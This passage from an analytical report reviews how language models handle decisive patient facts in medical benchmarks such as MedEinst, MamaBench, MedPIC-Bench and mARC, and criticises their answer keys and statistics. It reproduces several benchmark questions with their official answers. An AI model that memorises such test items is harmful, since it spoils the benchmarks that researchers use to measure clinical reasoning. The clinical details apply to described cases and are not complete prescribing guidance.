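Some apparent failures come from flawed questions. Liu, Liu and Wright (2026), in *Benchmark Integrity and Reasoning-Trace Errors in Medical Question Answering*, took the 63 of MedQA's 1,273 test questions that OpenAI's o1 got wrong and traced each to its original question bank. Fourteen depended on a picture that MedQA had left out. Another 12 were ambiguous, and the question banks had since corrected them. Together these 26 made up 41 per cent of o1's apparent errors.

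One of the ambiguous questions describes a 78-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease who has bacteria in her urine. She has no complaints, but her daughter says she has trouble finding things such as her keys. The official answer is to give no treatment, and the other three options are antibiotics. MedQA's wording leaves open whether her confusion is new. New confusion might be a symptom of an infection that needs treating, so a model could reasonably choose an antibiotic. In the corrected version, she "continues to manifest" symptoms of her known dementia, which makes clear that the confusion is not new.

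Leaving out the 26 faulty questions would raise o1's mark from 95 to 97 per cent. This is a little too high, because Liu and colleagues did not check the questions that o1 got right, and some of those must be faulty too. A right answer to a question with a missing picture would be somewhat suspect, since the model could not have seen the evidence for it.

Neither o1 nor o3-mini flagged a missing picture or an ambiguity in any of the 26 questions. GPT-5.2 Pro, a model from late 2025, flagged problems in six and answered the rest as if the case were complete. With real patients, a model that did this would be giving advice when it should have asked for the scan.

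Faulty questions probably had little effect on the experiment by Bedi and colleagues. If about 2 per cent of MedQA is faulty, as 26 in 1,273 would suggest, a sample of 68 would contain one or two faulty questions. Even a share several times higher could hardly explain falls of up to 26 correct answers, particularly as a model can be marked wrong on both versions of a faulty question, which would not add to the fall.

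Doubtful answer keys were more common among the hardest questions. In the four exams that Nananukul and Kejriwal used, all twelve models missed 107 of 3,076 questions, and on 94 of those at least eight models chose the same "wrong" answer. Claude Opus 5.5 checked the answer keys, and a second reviewer then tried to defend each key it had questioned. After both rounds, 65 of the 107 keys still looked wrong, outdated, ambiguous or no better than another option. None of the 60 easy questions in the same audit had a doubtful key. Language models can share mistakes, so doctors would need to confirm these verdicts. Removing every doubtful question raised each model's score by two or three points and barely changed their ranking.

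These faults limit what the exams can still measure. The best models in the study scored 94.7 per cent on MedQA, against 87 per cent for human experts, and a few bad questions could easily account for a one-point difference between two of these models.

In 11 of the 37 errors left after the audit by Liu and colleagues, o1's written reasoning gave too much weight to an unimportant detail and too little to a critical one. One patient was a 76-year-old man with chronic lung disease who had lost weight, was anaemic and had smoked heavily for decades, all of which pointed towards lung cancer. The model concentrated on his exposure to asbestos and the thickened patches it had left on the lining of his lungs. It seems to have focused on a familiar cue and neglected the facts that mattered, even though nobody had altered the question to cause this. But a model's written reasoning may not reflect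 what produced its answer. Testing whether the asbestos misled o1 would require giving it the same case without the asbestos.

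## Typical disease pictures with one finding replaced

A tester can check whether the asbestos misled o1 by swapping it for something else and seeing whether the diagnosis changes. In MedEinst, Chen and colleagues make this kind of swap in each control case, replacing a single finding with one that points to a competing disease. They released the preprint in January 2026 and published the study that July at ACL, a leading conference on language processing.

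### How the pairs are built

*DDXPlus* (Fansi Tchango, Goel and colleagues, 2022) contains about 1.3 million invented patients. A program chose an age, a sex and a disease for each patient, then added symptoms and medical history according to how often each occurs with that disease. The 49 diseases are all ones that doctors consider when a patient has a cough, a sore throat or trouble breathing, so many of them are easy to mix up. A rule-based diagnostic program from a telemedicine company then listed the possible diseases for each patient, with the probability of each disease.

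Chen and colleagues turned these records into pairs in four steps:

1. They kept only patients for whom the diagnostic program rated the true disease and its closest competitor as almost equally likely, with a gap of less than 0.5 per cent.
2. A language model rewrote each record as a first-person account. (The one example they print in full is still a list of statements such as "I have tachycardia", so the rewriting may have been light.)
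3. A language model picked out one phrase that is typical of the true disease but not of the competitor. It chose a finding of similar weight from the DDXPlus description of the competitor and rewrote the one sentence to contain it. The competitor then became the right answer.
4. GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each judged whether the altered case supported its new diagnosis. A pair stayed in the benchmark if at least two of them agreed that it did.

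Four physicians, each with more than eight years of experience, also reviewed 1,500 of the 5,383 pairs. They answered seven yes-or-no questions about each pair, such as whether both cases were believable and whether the edit was minimal. A reported 96.1 per cent of pairs were sound.

That figure can't be quite right, because a pair was supposed to pass all seven questions and only 94.3 per cent passed the question with the lowest pass rate. If 96.1 per cent is the average pass rate across the questions, the share of pairs that passed all seven could be anywhere from 73 to 94 per cent, depending on whether the same pairs failed several questions. No physician reviewed the other 3,883 pairs.

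### A collapsed lung becomes a blood clot

In case 100473, a 22-year-old man has sudden, knife-like pain on the right side of his chest that gets worse when he breathes in deeply. He is short of breath, his heart is racing and his blood oxygen is low. He smokes, and a relative has had a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung.

In the control case, he has had a spontaneous pneumothorax himself (one without an injury), and the right diagnosis is that he has another. In the altered case, he has instead had a deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in a deep vein, usually in the leg. The right diagnosis is now a pulmonary embolism, in which part of such a clot breaks off and blocks an artery in the lungs.

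The baseline model in this example diagnosed a pneumothorax both times. A young male smoker with sudden chest pain and a family history of pneumothorax is close to the textbook picture of the disease, and all of those cues remain in the altered case. The decisive fact, a previous clot, appears in one line near the end.

### Scores on the pairs

Chen and colleagues tested 15 models, each on its own and instructed to reason step by step. The table shows five of them, including Baichuan-M2-32B, which is adapted for medicine. The last column, calculated from the two accuracy figures, shows how often a model that got the control right also got the altered case right.

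| Model | Control accuracy (%) | Pair accuracy (%) | Trap rate (%) | Altered case right, given control right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.30 | 15.78 | 51.87 | 29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.58 | 10.97 | 60.90 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.09 | 12.36 | 42.98 | 29 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.25 | 11.86 | 43.46 | 29 |
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 45.03 | 7.18 | 66.10 | 16 |

GPT-5 got both cases right in about 16 of every 100 pairs. In 28 it got the control right but repeated that diagnosis for the altered patient, and in another 10 it got the control right but gave the altered patient a different wrong diagnosis. It got the control wrong in the remaining 46.

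When GPT-5 got the control right and the altered case wrong, it gave the old diagnosis almost three times out of four. If these were ordinary mistakes, we would expect it to name one of the other 47 diseases more often. A learned stereotype could have drawn the model towards the old diagnosis, but so could the patient's remaining symptoms, which often fit that diagnosis well.

After getting the control right, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 both found the new diagnosis 29 per cent of the time. Claude's trap rate was nine points lower because it more often named a third disease.

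Medical training did not seem to help. Baichuan-M2-32B had the highest trap rate of the 15 models, and MedGemma 27B's rate, 53.88 per cent, was also higher than GPT-5's. Lingshu-7B, another medical model, had the lowest rate, but it got only 15 per cent of the controls right.

Trap rates also varied by disease. They were high in almost every model for pneumonia and for pericarditis, an inflammation of the sac around the heart, but varied widely between models for influenza. The researchers suggest that models tend to choose common diseases. That may be part of the explanation, but pericarditis is not especially common, and a striking textbook picture might mislead a model just as well.

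### Not noticed, not used or explained away

A model can mishandle the decisive fact at different points in its reasoning. Chen and colleagues sorted the failures of three reasoning models, GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, into three groups according to what each model wrote about the new finding. The examples below are invented and use the man with chest pain.

- In "blindness", the model never mentions the finding. It might go straight from the man's age, his pain and his family history to a pneumothorax.
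- In "underthinking", the model mentions the finding but does little with it. It might list the previous clot under medical history and then diagnose a pneumothorax without comparing the two diseases.
- In "overthinking", the model finds a reason to set the finding aside. It might argue that the clot must have been treated long ago and has nothing to do with today's pain.

For GPT-5, the paper reports shares of 35, 43 and 22 per cent, but it is unclear about what they are shares of. It describes the first as a share of all errors and the other two as shares of the cases in which the model acknowledged the finding. Taken literally, this description would leave 35 per cent of the acknowledged cases in no group. Since the three numbers add up to 100, they are almost certainly all shares of GPT-5's errors.

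If so, GPT-5 mentioned the decisive fact in about 65 per cent of its errors and still gave the wrong diagnosis. In two-thirds of those errors, it barely used the fact. This doesn't fit well with the researchers' emphasis on blindness, or with their suggestion that strong models filter out unexpected findings before they start to reason, because GPT-5 more often mentioned the finding but gave it too little weight.

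GPT-5 sorted the errors, including its own, although human experts checked some of the results and agreed closely with it. A larger problem is that the groups depend on written reasoning, which may not show what produced the answer, as with o1's account of the asbestos. A tester could check for blindness more directly by deleting the new finding from the altered case and running it again. If the model's diagnoses stay the same over many runs, the finding had no effect on them, even if the reasoning mentioned it.

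### Whether the answers are really right and wrong

The main weakness of MedEinst is its choice of controls. These are meant to be typical patients for whom the familiar answer is clearly right, but the first step kept patients for whom the diagnostic program could hardly tell two diseases apart. If the program's probabilities are sound, there is no good reason to prefer either disease in the control case, and GPT-5's 54 per cent is about the best anyone could do.

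A trap rate of about 50 per cent can arise without any attachment to the familiar answer. Someone who always narrows a case down to the right two diseases and then tosses a coin will get 50 per cent of the controls right, with a pair accuracy of 25 per cent and a trap rate of 50 per cent. GPT-5's trap rate was similar, at 52 per cent, but its pair accuracy was well below 25 per cent, so it did worse than guessing between the two diseases.

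One sample patient printed by Fansi Tchango and colleagues gives reason to doubt the program's probabilities, though. She is a 79-year-old smoker with sudden, stabbing chest pain and chronic lung disease. She has had a spontaneous pneumothorax before, as have some of her relatives. She was generated as a pneumothorax patient, but the program ranks that diagnosis last of seven, at 6 per cent, behind several heart conditions. A doctor commenting on the case calls the diagnosis rare but possible at her age, and adds that the history lacks key questions about her heart.

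The same team also trained a system to name each patient's disease, and it was right for 99.2 per cent of the test patients. *CLIMB* (2026), a later benchmark that uses the same data, counts 134,529 test patients, so the system made roughly 1,060 errors. The MedEinst controls come from those test patients. Even if all of those errors had been among the 5,383 controls, the system would have diagnosed four in five of the controls correctly. The findings therefore usually identify the disease, at least among these simulated patients, and most of the near-ties must come from the diagnostic program.

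That partly supports the answer key, but it doesn't make the controls a fair medical test. The trained system could learn the simulator's patterns from a million simulated patients, and some of those patterns may have little to do with medicine. Fansi Tchango and colleagues also raised the rate of every rare disease to at least 10 per cent so that it would appear in the data. GPT-5 had none of this information. A model that favours common diseases, as doctors learn to do, will lose marks in a population where rare ones are so frequent.

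In the altered cases, the problem is that the new finding may shift the odds without settling the diagnosis. Suppose pneumothorax and embolism are equally likely at first. Removing a finding that is twice as likely with a pneumothorax makes the odds 2 to 1 in favour of an embolism, and adding one that is twice as likely with an embolism makes them 4 to 1. One in five such patients would still have a pneumothorax, and a model that gave that diagnosis would be marked as trapped. If each finding were ten times as likely with its own disease, the odds would be 100 to 1 and the answer key would almost always be right. MedEinst was built without any such calculation for the altered cases.

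The judges were also not asked whether the old diagnosis had become unlikely. They were shown the new diagnosis and asked whether it was "plausible and likely", but the old one could still be plausible.

In explaining how their diagnostic system solves case 100473, Chen and colleagues treat the man's previous clot as ruling out a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). A previous clot makes an embolism more likely, but a man who has had one can still have a pneumothorax. They also count the lack of a scan against pneumothorax, although no scan confirms the embolism either. A doctor would take both possibilities seriously and order imaging, which is not one of the answer options. This case is a much weaker example of a decisive fact than the patient who has no brain.

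Having physicians diagnose a sample of the altered cases without seeing the answer key would be a good way to settle the matter. If nearly all of them chose the new diagnosis, the trap rates could be accepted as reported. The physicians in this study reviewed the quality of the pairs, but the paper reports no score for doctors taking the test.

GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro helped to choose the cases and were then tested on them. If this overlap had any effect, it should have favoured them, since a model is more likely to approve a case if it rates the new diagnosis as convincing. The overlap therefore can't easily explain the high trap rates of GPT-5 and Gemini.

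### Are stronger models more easily trapped?

Chen and colleagues conclude that more accurate models are more easily trapped, citing GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the highest control accuracy and trap rates above 50 per cent. Across all 15 models, control accuracy and trap rate tend to rise together, with a correlation of about 0.5. With so few models, this correlation falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and it depends heavily on a few of them.

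Comparisons within one family of models suggest the opposite. The trap rate was 54 per cent for Qwen3 with 14 billion parameters, and 43 per cent for both the 32-billion and 235-billion versions. In cases where the model got the control right, GPT-5 and the far smaller Qwen3-32B found the new diagnosis equally often, and Gemini found it less often than either. These results give little reason to think that greater ability makes the error more likely, but they suggest that it did not reduce the error much among these models from 2025.

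### Paired cases in maternal and child health

*MamaBench* (Adewuyi, Sotome and colleagues, 2026) avoided some of these problems because people wrote its cases. Three clinicians specialising in obstetrics, gynaecology and paediatrics wrote 217 pairs covering 371 conditions. Each case is in the words of a patient or parent, such as a mother whose ten-day-old baby, delivered by a traditional birth attendant, is refusing to eat. The clinicians changed as few details as they could to shift the diagnosis, using five kinds of change. The examples in this table are illustrations and do not come from the benchmark.

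| Kind of change | Example | Effect on the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| A different symptom | Bleeding in late pregnancy comes with severe, constant pain instead of no pain | From a low-lying placenta to one that is separating from the womb |
| Greater severity | A child with a cough and fast breathing is now too drowsy to drink | From pneumonia to severe pneumonia |
| A different risk factor | A newborn struggling to breathe was born at term through fluid stained with stool, instead of ten weeks early | From immature lungs to inhaled stool |
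| Different timing | A newborn's jaundice begins on the first day instead of the third | From common, usually harmless jaundice to a possible blood disorder |
| An additional illness | A pale, tired toddler also has sickle-cell disease | From iron deficiency to a possible sickle-cell complication |

Several of these changes would alter the patient's care that day, so missing one could be dangerous. They also show that a fact as ordinary as a date can be decisive, not only a rare disease or unusual anatomy.

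The table below gives the results for the five models that Adewuyi and colleagues tested without any added search system.

| Model | Control accuracy (%) | Pair accuracy (%) | Altered case wrong, given control right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 54.8 | 27.2 | 50.4 |
| Nemotron 120B | 72.4 | 47.0 | 35.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 76.0 | 45.6 | 40.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.4 | 57.6 | 25.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.0 | 60.8 | 25.8 |

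They call the last column the bias trap rate, the name used for MedEinst, and define fixation the same way, as repeating the control's diagnosis. But their formula counts every wrong answer to the altered case, including diagnoses other than the control's. By that formula, GPT-5's rate on MedEinst would be 71 per cent instead of 52. GPT-5.4's 26 per cent and GPT-5's 52 per cent are therefore different measures, taken from different models and sets of cases.

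On MamaBench, the more accurate models also did better on the altered cases, which counts against the idea that more capable models handle such cases worse. This evidence is not conclusive, because the measure includes every kind of mistake and so favours models that make fewer mistakes overall.

Whether MamaBench detects fixation at all is uncertain. For GPT-4o, working with a search system that the researchers designed, they report how many pairs fell into each group:

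| | Altered case right | Altered case wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control right | 107 | 60 | 36% |
| Control wrong | 32 | 18 | 36% |

GPT-4o missed the altered case equally often whether or not it had solved the control. It got both cases right in 49.3 per cent of pairs, the rate expected for two unrelated questions that it answers correctly 77 and 64 per cent of the time. Much of the gap between control accuracy and pair accuracy arises because getting two questions right is harder than getting one right, though the paper presents the gap as a sign of fragility.

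Fixation on the familiar answer could still be present. A model that is strong in a subject should tend to get both cases right, and fixation could cancel out that advantage. But the same counts could also come from a model that makes ordinary mistakes, and makes more of them on the altered cases because those are harder.

The researchers' analysis of 113 failures also found a mixture of causes. The model missed critical information in 49 per cent and reasoned too little in 32 per cent. Another 11 per cent were factual errors, which reflect gaps in knowledge rather than habit, and 9 per cent were overthinking. Missed information made up a larger share of these failures than blindness did of GPT-5's failures on MedEinst, though the two studies used different models, cases and categories.

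Marking may account for some of the errors too. Claude Opus 4.5 graded all the answers, with instructions to be lenient about names but strict about details that change treatment. If a child's pneumonia has become severe and the model answers "pneumonia", the answer is probably marked wrong. The model might have stuck to the milder case, or it might have recognised the danger and left out the word "severe". Reading the advice that came with the diagnosis would often show which. Counting the wrong answers that repeat the control's diagnosis would measure fixation as MamaBench defines it.

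## Patient facts that switch a drug rule on or off

Prescribing is a cleaner test than diagnosis because many drug-safety rules are written down with the patient facts that trigger them. One rule is to reduce the dose of tramadol, an opioid painkiller, in older adults with a creatinine clearance below 30 millilitres a minute. Creatinine clearance measures how well the kidneys filter the blood, and a low figure means they are working poorly. A tester can describe one older patient with a clearance of 24 and another with 52, and know that the rule requires a lower dose only for the first.

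Hou, Liu and colleagues built a test called MedPIC-Bench from rules like this one and gave it to 28 language models (*Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning*, 2026).

### From written rules to questions

The *American Geriatrics Society 2023 updated AGS Beers Criteria®*, one of the main sources, lists drugs that older adults should usually avoid. The nursing institute HIGN describes its five categories: drugs to avoid in general, drugs to avoid with certain diseases, drugs to use with caution, harmful combinations, and drugs to avoid or adjust when the kidneys work poorly. Other sources covered pregnancy, breastfeeding and childhood.

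Hou and colleagues kept only recommendations that depend on a stated patient fact. For each one, they recorded the drug, the patients it covers, the fact that triggers it, the action to take and any exceptions. A language model drafted these records, and people checked every field against the source. Fixed scripts then turned the records into questions, and experts reviewed every question. Reviewers initially agreed 85.3 per cent of the time on whether a question was valid, and the team dropped any question they could not settle.

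Of the 467 remaining questions, 284 are guideline questions, which describe one fixed patient. The other 183 are changed-fact questions, in which the scripts altered a fact such as the patient's age or kidney function. These include 89 linked pairs. For a closer comparison, the researchers used 67 pairs in which a rule applies to one patient but not the other.

Each model saw the two halves of a pair separately. A question can have several right options, and a model gets credit only if it selects all of them and no others. The table gives results for eight models and the average for all 28.

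| Model | Guideline questions (%) | Changed-fact questions (%) | Rule applies (%) | Rule does not apply (%) | Pair accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.7 | 69.9 | 74.6 | 77.9 | 48.3 |
| GPT-5 | 83.5 | 63.4 | 70.4 | 61.8 | 38.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 78.2 | 52.5 | 63.4 | 42.6 | 29.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.6 | 48.1 | 62.0 | 35.3 | 21.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.6 | 44.8 | 63.4 | 27.9 | 20.2 |
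| Qwen3.5-27B | 78.2 | 55.7 | 67.6 | 51.5 | 31.5 |
| MedGemma 27B | 67.6 | 51.4 | 76.1 | 32.4 | 23.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.7 | 33.3 | 53.5 | 10.3 | 5.6 |
| Mean of all 28 | 63.6 | 45.1 | 57.7 | 37.1 | 20.0 |

Every model did worse on the changed-fact questions. The average gap was 18.5 points (95 per cent interval 12.6 to 24.0), so a few odd questions probably don't explain it. But the two sets contain different questions, and the changed-fact set may be harder in other ways that explain some of the gap.

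The mean pair accuracy of 20.0 per cent is not as bad as it looks, because it is close to the rate expected for two unrelated questions, about 21 per cent (57.7 per cent of 37.1 per cent). The same was true of MamaBench. Which half of the pair models get wrong is more informative.

### One patient, two kidney results

One changed-fact question describes a 73-year-old man with chronic back pain that non-opioid painkillers do not control well enough. His creatinine clearance is 52. The question asks which drugs need a lower dose because of his kidney function, and the options are acetaminophen (paracetamol), codeine, hydrocodone, tramadol and "None of the above". Tramadol needs a lower dose when clearance is below 30, so the right answer is "None of the above". With a clearance of 24, it would be tramadol.

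Lingshu-32B, a model adapted for medicine, cited the clearance of 52 and identified "None of the above" as correct. Its output then stated that tramadol can build up in patients with moderate kidney impairment, and it gave tramadol as its final answer. That risk has a real basis, but the threshold marks where it should change the dose. Ordinary prescribing software can check this by comparing the patient's clearance with the threshold.

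This mistake was typical. When models got a question wrong because they failed to drop a rule, they mentioned the changed fact in 85.6 per cent of their answers and kept the same choice of drugs in 69.8 per cent, so they must have done both in at least 55 per cent. They may have been doing little more than copying out the patient's details, but mentioning the fact makes it less likely that they simply failed to notice it. GPT-5 likewise mentioned the decisive fact in about two-thirds of its errors on MedEinst.

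Accuracy also varied widely with the kind of fact. This table shows the mean accuracy on changed-fact questions for the six kinds that Hou and colleagues compared. The examples were added for this report.

| Patient information | Example of a rule | Mean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A disease or condition | Avoid ibuprofen in an older adult who has had a stomach ulcer | 30.0 |
| Several facts combined | Avoid opioids after repeated falls, unless the pain is severe and sudden | 37.7 |
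| Another drug | Avoid combining an opioid with a benzodiazepine sedative | 39.1 |
| Age | Do not give codeine to a child under 12 | 46.8 |
| Kidney function or dose | Reduce tramadol if creatinine clearance is below 30 | 51.5 |
| Pregnancy | Do not give the acne drug isotretinoin in pregnancy | 84.5 |

Pregnancy may be the easiest fact for models to apply because it is directly linked to well-known warnings. A past illness or a combination of facts more often limits a warning or makes an exception to it. Drug interactions also gave older models trouble in *RxSafeBench* (2025), which asked models to choose a suitable drug during a simulated consultation. The best proprietary model on the interaction cases, GPT-4, scored 30 per cent, while the best proprietary score on cases where a patient's condition ruled out a drug was 46 per cent. Those cases did not come in pairs, so a wrong choice could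 reflect missing knowledge as easily as a failure to apply it.

### Missed dangers and needless warnings

A model can miss a danger when a drug rule applies, or warn of one when the rule does not apply. If the man with back pain had a clearance of 24 and the model missed the danger, tramadol could build up in his body and cause drowsiness, a seizure or dangerously slow breathing. If his clearance were 52, a needless warning could leave him on too small a dose and still in pain.

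Needless warnings were more common in this test. On average, models were right 57.7 per cent of the time when the rule applied and 37.1 per cent when it did not. Of the 28 models, 25 did better when it applied. In the 67 matched pairs, models of every type got only the case where the rule applied right more than twice as often as they got only the other case right. The warning seems to be the familiar answer here. A model may have learned to link tramadol and weak kidneys with a lower dose, while the threshold may have little influence on its answer.

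These percentages overstate how often models made either mistake outright. A model that names three of four dangerous drugs is marked wrong, even though it missed only one. When a rule did not apply, models were wrong 62.9 per cent of the time, and 69.8 per cent of those wrong answers kept the old selection. Models therefore kept the old selection in about 44 per cent of all answers to these questions, which is a better estimate of how often they repeated a warning that no longer applied.

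A model also gave needless warnings when it reviewed real patients' records. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on the coded records of 277 patients in north-west England, and an experienced clinician checked its advice. The model flagged all 206 patients who had a medication problem, but also 12 of the 71 who did not.

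The finding that the model missed no patients probably overstates its accuracy, because the clinician saw the model's advice while judging each case and may have been swayed by it. The model also missed individual problems in some of the patients it flagged. When the researchers ran the cases again, it flagged 96.4 per cent of the patients it had flagged the first time, but also 37.1 per cent of those it had not. Its needless warnings were therefore much less consistent than its justified ones.

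Some of the model's advice would have added an unwanted treatment or taken away a useful one. An 80-year-old woman with heart failure, kidney disease and frailty had stopped four heart medicines nine months earlier, and the model recommended restarting all of them. Another patient took ramipril, a blood-pressure drug, as a 2.5 mg and a 1.25 mg tablet because no single tablet contains 3.75 mg. The model treated the second prescription as a duplicate and advised stopping it, even though it had been told in its instructions that doctors often combine prescriptions to reach a dose.

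The clinician judged that 48.3 per cent of the model's failures would cause no harm if someone followed the advice without checking it, 43.5 per cent would cause mild harm and 7.5 per cent moderate harm. In the one failure that could have caused severe harm, the model advised a patient to stop verapamil immediately, without recognising that the drug was controlling the patient's heart rate. The model's instructions included "Stop verapamil immediately" as an example of good advice for a patient who also takes a beta-blocker. The example may have prompted this advice, though a single case isn't enough to establish that.

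A missed danger is often worse than a needless warning, but these cases show that a system that warns about everything is also unsafe, because needless warnings can interrupt treatment a patient needs.

### Does medical training help?

On the changed-fact questions, the 12 medical models averaged 38.3 per cent, the nine general models 45.5 per cent and the seven proprietary ones 56.2 per cent. Seven of the medical models have fewer than 10 billion parameters, compared with two of the general models, so the lower medical average does not show that medical training makes models worse. Among models with 27 to 35 billion parameters, the four medical ones averaged 47.3 per cent and the three general ones 47.9 per cent.

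Hou and colleagues nevertheless conclude that medical specialisation improves performance. Their main evidence is MedGemma 27B, which Google adapted from its general model Gemma 3 27B. MedGemma scored 51.4 per cent on the changed-fact questions and Gemma scored 33.3 per cent. MedGemma scored about 22 points higher than Gemma both when the rule applied and when it did not, so the gap between those two conditions stayed at about 43 points. Medical training seems to have made this model better at the subject without reducing its tendency to warn too often.

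Another family of models gives less support to the claim. HuatuoGPT-o1 is a medical model built on Llama 3.1. Its 8-billion-parameter version scored slightly higher than the Llama model of the same size (35.5 per cent against 33.3), but its 70-billion version scored lower (42.1 against 47.0).

On the NHS records, Normand and colleagues also found that MedGemma averaged 0.24 and Gemma 0.20, on a scale from 0 to 1 where higher is better. The general model gpt-oss-20b, which is smaller than either, scored 0.33. Medical training can help, but the choice of underlying model seems to matter at least as much.

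The best model in the drug-rule study was a general-purpose one, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was slightly better at dropping a rule than at applying one. It correctly dropped a rule 77.9 per cent of the time, compared with 27.9 per cent for its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. A bias towards needless warnings is therefore avoidable in language models. But newer models are not always better, since GPT-5.2 did worse than GPT-5 on the same questions.

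### Weaknesses of the drug-rule test

When a rule stops applying, the right answer is often "None of the above", and models also tended not to choose that kind of option in the altered exam questions. Some of the errors that look like models repeating old warnings could have the same cause. The wording of the question about the man with back pain, which asks which painkiller "requires dose reduction", also suggests that one of them does. The format can't fully explain the errors, though, because the model in the NHS study had no list of options and still flagged patients who had no problem.

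The answer keys are also less reliable than they should be for a test based on written rules. Three questions in the released set, *MedPIC Bench*, describe an older patient with the same type of heart failure, no current symptoms and normal kidneys. All three offer the combination drug dextromethorphan-quinidine as an option. One key lists it as a drug to avoid and the other two don't, so a model that applies the rule consistently must get at least one question wrong. In another question, a woman has no heart failure, but the key still lists pioglitazone, a diabetes drug that patients with symptomatic heart failure should avoid, which looks like a needless warning. All four are guideline questions, but similar mistakes in the changed-fact questions would directly affect the pairs.

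Even with perfect answer keys, 89 pairs would be too few to rank models with similar scores, since each pair is worth 1.1 percentage points. The test is also a limited guide to current systems because, although it includes some models from 2026, it leaves out GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.5.

Hou and colleagues report no scores for doctors or pharmacists, so it is unclear how far the models fall short of people. *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* offers a rough comparison from a different task, in which participants looked for prescribing errors in 91 scenarios. Pharmacists working with a language model reached 61 per cent accuracy, better than either alone. People may also find some of these drug rules difficult, but only a trial with the same pairs could show whether they too give needless warnings more often than they miss dangers.

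## Whether models that reason at length avoid the error

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of working before it answers, which should give it more chances to take into account a fact that rules out the familiar answer. The best evidence that this helps comes from mARC, the test that includes the question about the patient with no brain. MedEinst provides evidence against it, since GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 gave the familiar but wrong answer to about half of its trap questions.

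### The mARC questions

Kim and colleagues wrote all 100 questions themselves, in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each question uses at least one of three devices:

- A familiar cue appears next to a fact that makes the familiar answer impossible, as with the blood thinner and the missing brain.
- The case leaves out something a doctor would need to know before acting, and one of the options is to get more information. Such an option appears in 53 of the questions.
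- A measurement crosses a familiar threshold that does not apply to this patient.

One question with a misleading threshold is about a man who has spent his whole life on a space station, where his blood pressure is normally about 90/60. He arrives in the emergency department apparently asleep, with a slow pulse and a pressure of 75/59. The right answer is to try to wake him. GPT-4o's response mentioned that his normal pressure was low, but its answer was still norepinephrine, a powerful drug for raising blood pressure.

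The question with the imaginary forehead cuff describes a four-year-old boy who was born without a left arm, lost his right arm below the elbow a month ago, and now has broken legs from a car accident. An experienced nurse measured his blood pressure on the right arm as 55/30. He is in distress, his mouth is dry, and he says his arms and legs hurt. The options are to give his heart an electric shock, recheck the pressure on his forehead, put a cast on his broken arm, start maintenance fluids through a drip, or send him home. The official answer is to start the fluids, but OpenAI's o1 chose to recheck the pressure on his forehead.

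A doctor could reasonably object to this question. Kim and colleagues doubt the reading because it comes from an amputated limb, but an amputation below the elbow leaves the upper arm, where the cuff normally goes. If the reading is right, the boy's blood pressure is dangerously low and he needs a lot of fluid or blood quickly, not the slow drip that "maintenance" implies. The fluids are still the best of the five options, so the answer key is defensible, but the question is a less clear example of a familiar habit being misapplied than the one about the patient with no brain.

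### From 52 to 75 per cent

In the first study, five doctors (three internists, a paediatrician and a neurologist) took the test online with a two-hour limit and averaged 66 per cent. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52 per cent. DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 50 per cent, and o1 scored 48 per cent. The doctors did better than each of these models by a statistically significant margin. Kim and colleagues give 19 December 2024 as their cut-off date for models, but both DeepSeek models came out after that and do not appear in the February 2025 preprint, so the team must have added them later.

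The same models do extremely well on ordinary exam questions. o1 leads the ranking in Vals AI's *MedQA* (2026) with 96.5 per cent, and Vals AI has stopped testing new models on that exam because scores are near the maximum. *Medical Reasoning in LLMs* (Moëll, Sand Aronsson and Akbar, 2025) compared DeepSeek-R1's reasoning with that of medical experts, and the model got 93 of 100 MedQA cases right.

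Three medical models, MedAlpaca and two versions of Meditron, scored close to zero on mARC, although guessing among five options would give about 20 per cent. Kim and colleagues found that their answers strayed from the question. The models could not handle the test, so their scores do not measure attachment to familiar answers.

Long reasoning made little difference in this first round. DeepSeek built R1 from the same base model as V3 and trained it to reason at length, but R1 scored only two points higher. V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are not reasoning models, both did slightly better than the reasoning model o1.

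In January 2026, Shidara and colleagues reported very different results for newer models. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 75 per cent. Its score and those of Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 Fast in reasoning mode did not differ significantly from the doctors' average. All the reasoning models ran at their highest effort setting. GPT-5.1 got the question about the injured boy right, rejecting the forehead and treating him according to his condition.

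The models and the doctors may still differ in ability, even though the study found no significant difference. The doctors' average is again 66 per cent, apparently from the same five people, with a 95 per cent interval of 55 to 75. With so few doctors, the study could easily miss a real difference of several points in either direction. Claude's interval, 74 to 76, is too narrow to account for the choice of questions. It seems to reflect only how much the score varied when Claude answered the same questions again. On a different set of 100 questions of the same kind, the score could easily be eight points higher or lower.

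mARC still seems to be hard for most models. In an independent evaluation, *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 models on a large collection of medical benchmarks. The models averaged 37 per cent on mARC and 78 per cent on MedQA. Many of the 61 are small open models, so we can infer little from the average about what the best ones can do.

### How much of the gain comes from reasoning

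Shidara and colleagues credit advances in reasoning for the improvement. But the new models also differ from the old ones in size, training data and training methods, and a comparison between generations cannot separate the effect of reasoning from the effects of these other differences.

A better test is to run one model at several levels of reasoning effort. Warner and colleagues did this with OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, which have low, medium and high settings. More reasoning raised scores on almost every test. They name two exceptions, and mARC is not one of them. This is fairly good evidence that longer reasoning helps. But one of the exceptions is a test of whether a model can recognise that "none of the above" is correct, which is similar to the altered exam questions that models had so much trouble with.

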